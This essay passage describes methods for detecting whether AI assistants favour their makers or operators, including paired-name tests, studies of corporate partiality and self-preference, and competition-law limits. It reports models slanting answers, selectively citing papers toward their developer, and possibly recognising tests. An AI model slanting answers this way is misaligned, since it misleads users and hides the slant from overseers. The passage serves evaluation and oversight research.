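Testers can check whether an assistant's answers favour its operator without access to the model's weights. For example, they could ask a pension company's assistant whether a fund that charges 1 percent a year is good value, naming the company's own fund in one conversation and a rival's in another, with every other word the same. A judge who can't see the names then decides which answer is more favourable, and the testers repeat this with many questions.

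Suppose the judge compares 400 pairs and finds that 58 percent favour the company's own fund. Without any bias, we would expect 50 percent. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from that by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The result is therefore

(0.58 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 3.2

standard errors from an even split. Chance would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, only about once in 700 tests. That calculation assumes 400 independent pairs. If the testers had only 20 questions and asked each 20 times, the standard error could be as high as 11 points, and 58 percent would be unremarkable.

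Even a result that rules out chance doesn't show intent, because the assistant's training texts may have included a lot of the company's advertising.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to questions about AI companies. In one question, the user is thinking of investing in a named company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini had a slight bias against Google.

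The results were similar when a user deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a duller, better-paid one asked for research on how much interesting work matters. According to one relevant paper, employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the duller one. This paper appeared in 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user who saw only one list of papers could not tell what another user's list contained. When Anthropic made the offer, about 55 percent of Fable 5's answers did mention a possible conflict of interest, compared with less than 1 percent for most of the other models.

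Betley and colleagues also had programming agents pick the best of four answers. All four came from the same model but were labelled with different models' names. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled as an older Claude model 37 percent of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26 percent. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on a set of everyday requests but not on the proofs. On the everyday requests, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed the bias in both agents. An operator or a careful user can therefore fix some of these biases with a simple instruction once somebody has found them. The study is a poor basis for ranking companies, though, because the researchers developed most of their questions by trying them on Claude.

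Swapping names can mislead when the companies differ. A model's answers might be harsher about one company because that company behaved worse. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, dealt with this by comparing models as well as companies. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable each answer was. A mild story about xAI should get mild answers from every company's models, so partiality is any extra favourability towards xAI in the answers from xAI's own models. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results.

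On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism and 0 none, they found the following.

| Company | Partiality of its models towards it |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The last three figures are too close to zero to be evidence of bias either way. Partiality doesn't follow market share, since Google's and Meta's models show none despite those companies' huge audiences, and the two most partial companies have far smaller ones. xAI is also the company where one man has the most complete control, but seven companies are too few to establish a pattern.

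The newest models were the least partial at all four companies where Finke and Casper found an effect. This may be real progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper list three possible causes of the partiality: the company may have intended it, the company may have caused it by accident, or the model may have developed it independently. Their data can't show which is right.

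*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) suggests how favouritism could arise without anyone ordering it. The researchers gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to assign each word to one of two AI models. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o overwhelmingly gave the good words to GPT. The preference disappeared through the API, where no system prompt identifies the model. When the researchers added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, 94 percent of its choices favoured GPT over Gemini, compared with under 1 percent when the line identified it as Gemini.

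If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be loyal to OpenAI, we would expect that loyalty to persist when the model was given a false name. Instead, its preference shifted to match the name, and a similar effect appeared even with an invented model called Kingo. The pension company's assistant might therefore favour the pension company simply because its prompt says whom it works for. The customer would get the same slanted answer as if the company had asked for it, but an investigator would find no instruction to slant it.

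Favouritism can also affect the code an assistant writes. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models often use certain companies' services, such as Google's speech recognition, and rarely use popular alternatives. They sometimes replace a service already in the user's code. Plentiful examples of these services in the training data could explain much of this, but the companies gain customers whatever the cause.

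### Whether users leave, and how fast they recover

To measure how many users leave because of a harmful change, a researcher needs a comparison group, since some users leave every month anyway. If 6 percent of affected users leave within three months of learning about the change, and 4 percent of similar unaffected users leave in the same period, the change drove away about 2 percent of affected users. The companies have the records for this comparison but little reason to publish them.

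WhatsApp shows how difficult it would be to interpret the number of users who leave a service after a controversy. In January 2021 it announced new privacy terms, and its rival Telegram gained 25 million users in three days. WhatsApp had about two billion users at the time and has since passed three billion. Many people stayed because their friends did, which is a form of dependence. But others had learned that the change was smaller than rumoured, and some installed both apps. Friends matter less to the choice of an AI assistant, so it would be more worrying if few people left one after a serious slant in its answers was well publicised.

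Recovery is easier to test, because a deployer doesn't need to wait for a real cut-off. The pension company could switch off its main supplier for a day and count how many questions its backup handled correctly. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to make and test plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Supervisors may therefore already have some of the best evidence. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a missed opportunity to measure recovery.

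A failed drill may only mean that the company was badly prepared. If well-prepared companies also took months to recover, even though rival suppliers had spare capacity, that would be much stronger evidence of dependence on the supplier.

### When separate products shift together

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so similar answers from two brands don't show that one upstream company controls both. Answers that change at the same time are better evidence. If six pension assistants under different names all begin to describe switching as risky in the same week, a shared update is a likely cause. To detect this, testers would need to put the same questions to every brand regularly, starting before the update.

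Customers of several companies could lose the same model at about the same time without any single person deciding it, and data from Chauvin and colleagues contain a possible example. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for an older DeepSeek model to a newer one. The researchers also detected changes in the older model at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and suspect a similar swap. DeepSeek couldn't have forced these changes, because each host held its own copy of the weights. Each host may have decided separately that the old model was no longer worth running.

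### Measuring the gap between internal and public models

The choice of scale can affect whether the gap between two models appears to widen. Suppose a public model gets 90 percent of questions right and an internal one gets 99 percent. A year later, the figures are 99 and 99.9 percent. The gap has shrunk from 9 points to 0.9, but the public model still makes ten times as many errors as the internal one.

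Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove a general version of this point. They compare leading models, whose developers spend ever more on computing power, with cheaper models whose developers spend a fixed amount. Both improve as hardware and methods improve, but the leaders improve faster. If the effective computing power of the leaders grows as bᵗ and that of the cheap models as aᵗ, with b greater than a and both greater than 1, the gap on a performance measure P is

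P(bᵗ) − P(aᵗ)

when both start from one unit. Any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, brings this gap to zero eventually, because both models approach the maximum. If P is the logarithm of computing power, the gap is

t × (log b − log a)

which grows forever. The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious maximum, so a company that cares about long tasks may see the leaders pull further ahead while one that needs short answers sees cheap models catch up. The proof concerns the very long run, so it doesn't predict what will happen by 2030.

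The same problem arises in comparing a developer's internal models with its public ones. Measuring the gap in months avoids much of it. If an internal model reached 99 percent accuracy on a test in March and a public one did so in October, the lag is seven months, whether the tester counts correct answers or errors. The same lag may still matter more when progress is rapid. But outsiders know only the dates for internal models that developers choose to disclose. A longer lag could also mean the developer is testing its models more carefully.

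### Counting the people who can approve a change

An auditor could count the people who must approve a change by tracing several real changes through a company's records, then trying a harmless unauthorised edit to see who stops it. The auditor should count separately for system prompts, routing, classifiers and weights, and include only people who can refuse without risking their jobs. Five approvers whom the same executive can dismiss may give users little more protection than one.

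Outsiders now learn about companies' approval procedures mostly when they fail, as xAI's did in May 2025. Letting a few people approve a change isn't always bad. OpenAI could restrain the flattering version of GPT-4o within two days partly because it could edit the prompt quickly. A company can keep that speed if it requires several people to make a change but lets one person undo it.

### Whether competition law already covers these harms

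A competition lawyer might object that none of this needs new measurements, because competition law has never been only about prices. The objection has considerable merit, since market power includes the ability to lower quality, and a slanted answer is a worse product. The European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for giving its own shopping service better placement in search results, a practice much like an assistant favouring its operator. Germany's competition authority ruled against Facebook in 2019 over how it combined users' data, and the European Union's highest court confirmed in 2023 that competition authorities may consider privacy rules. British ministers can intervene in media mergers to protect a range of views. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which Finke and Casper cite, also bars designated "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own products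 above similar ones from rivals.

These powers should deal with some of the worst cases, particularly if a large operator steers customers towards its own products. But rules on abuse of dominance apply only to dominant companies, and the Digital Markets Act applies only to gatekeepers. A developer can slant its assistant without being either. The ban on favourable ranking concerns products and services, so it may not cover an assistant that plays down its maker's scandals or praises a politician. Consumer law fills part of this gap because it forbids sellers of any size from misleading customers, but it is less help when the assistant's statements are all true and the slant comes from omissions.

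Competition cases are slow. The European Commission opened its Google Shopping case in 2010, and the appeals ended in 2024. In that time, the operator of an AI assistant could change the assistant's instructions thousands of times.

More competition also wouldn't remove every kind of control. An authority could find that sellers compete fairly on price and quality while a few people still decide what very many users read. Authorities would need the seven measurements even for cases that existing law covers, because they can't punish undetected favouritism.

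### Expert ratings of the risk

In the 2026 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts who work on AI risk about "power centralization", defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups. On average, the experts gave it an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual, and an 11 percent chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. When each expert picked the three most worrying of 24 risks, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

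The 18 percent is the average of the panel's opinions. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 12.1 to 24.8 percent for that average, but the true risk could easily lie outside it. The participants know a lot about AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. There is no historical frequency to check the ratings against. The participants answered between September and November 2025, so their ratings don't reflect anything that happened in 2026.

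The fall from 18 to 11 percent doesn't show that any particular remedy works, because the study left each expert to imagine the countermeasures. The ratings also can't separate concentrated control from ordinary market concentration, because the definition includes an unfair distribution of benefits, and financial losses above 100 billion dollars count as catastrophic. A few sellers could pass that threshold by overcharging a billion users by a little more than 100 dollars each, without changing any of the answers their AI systems give.
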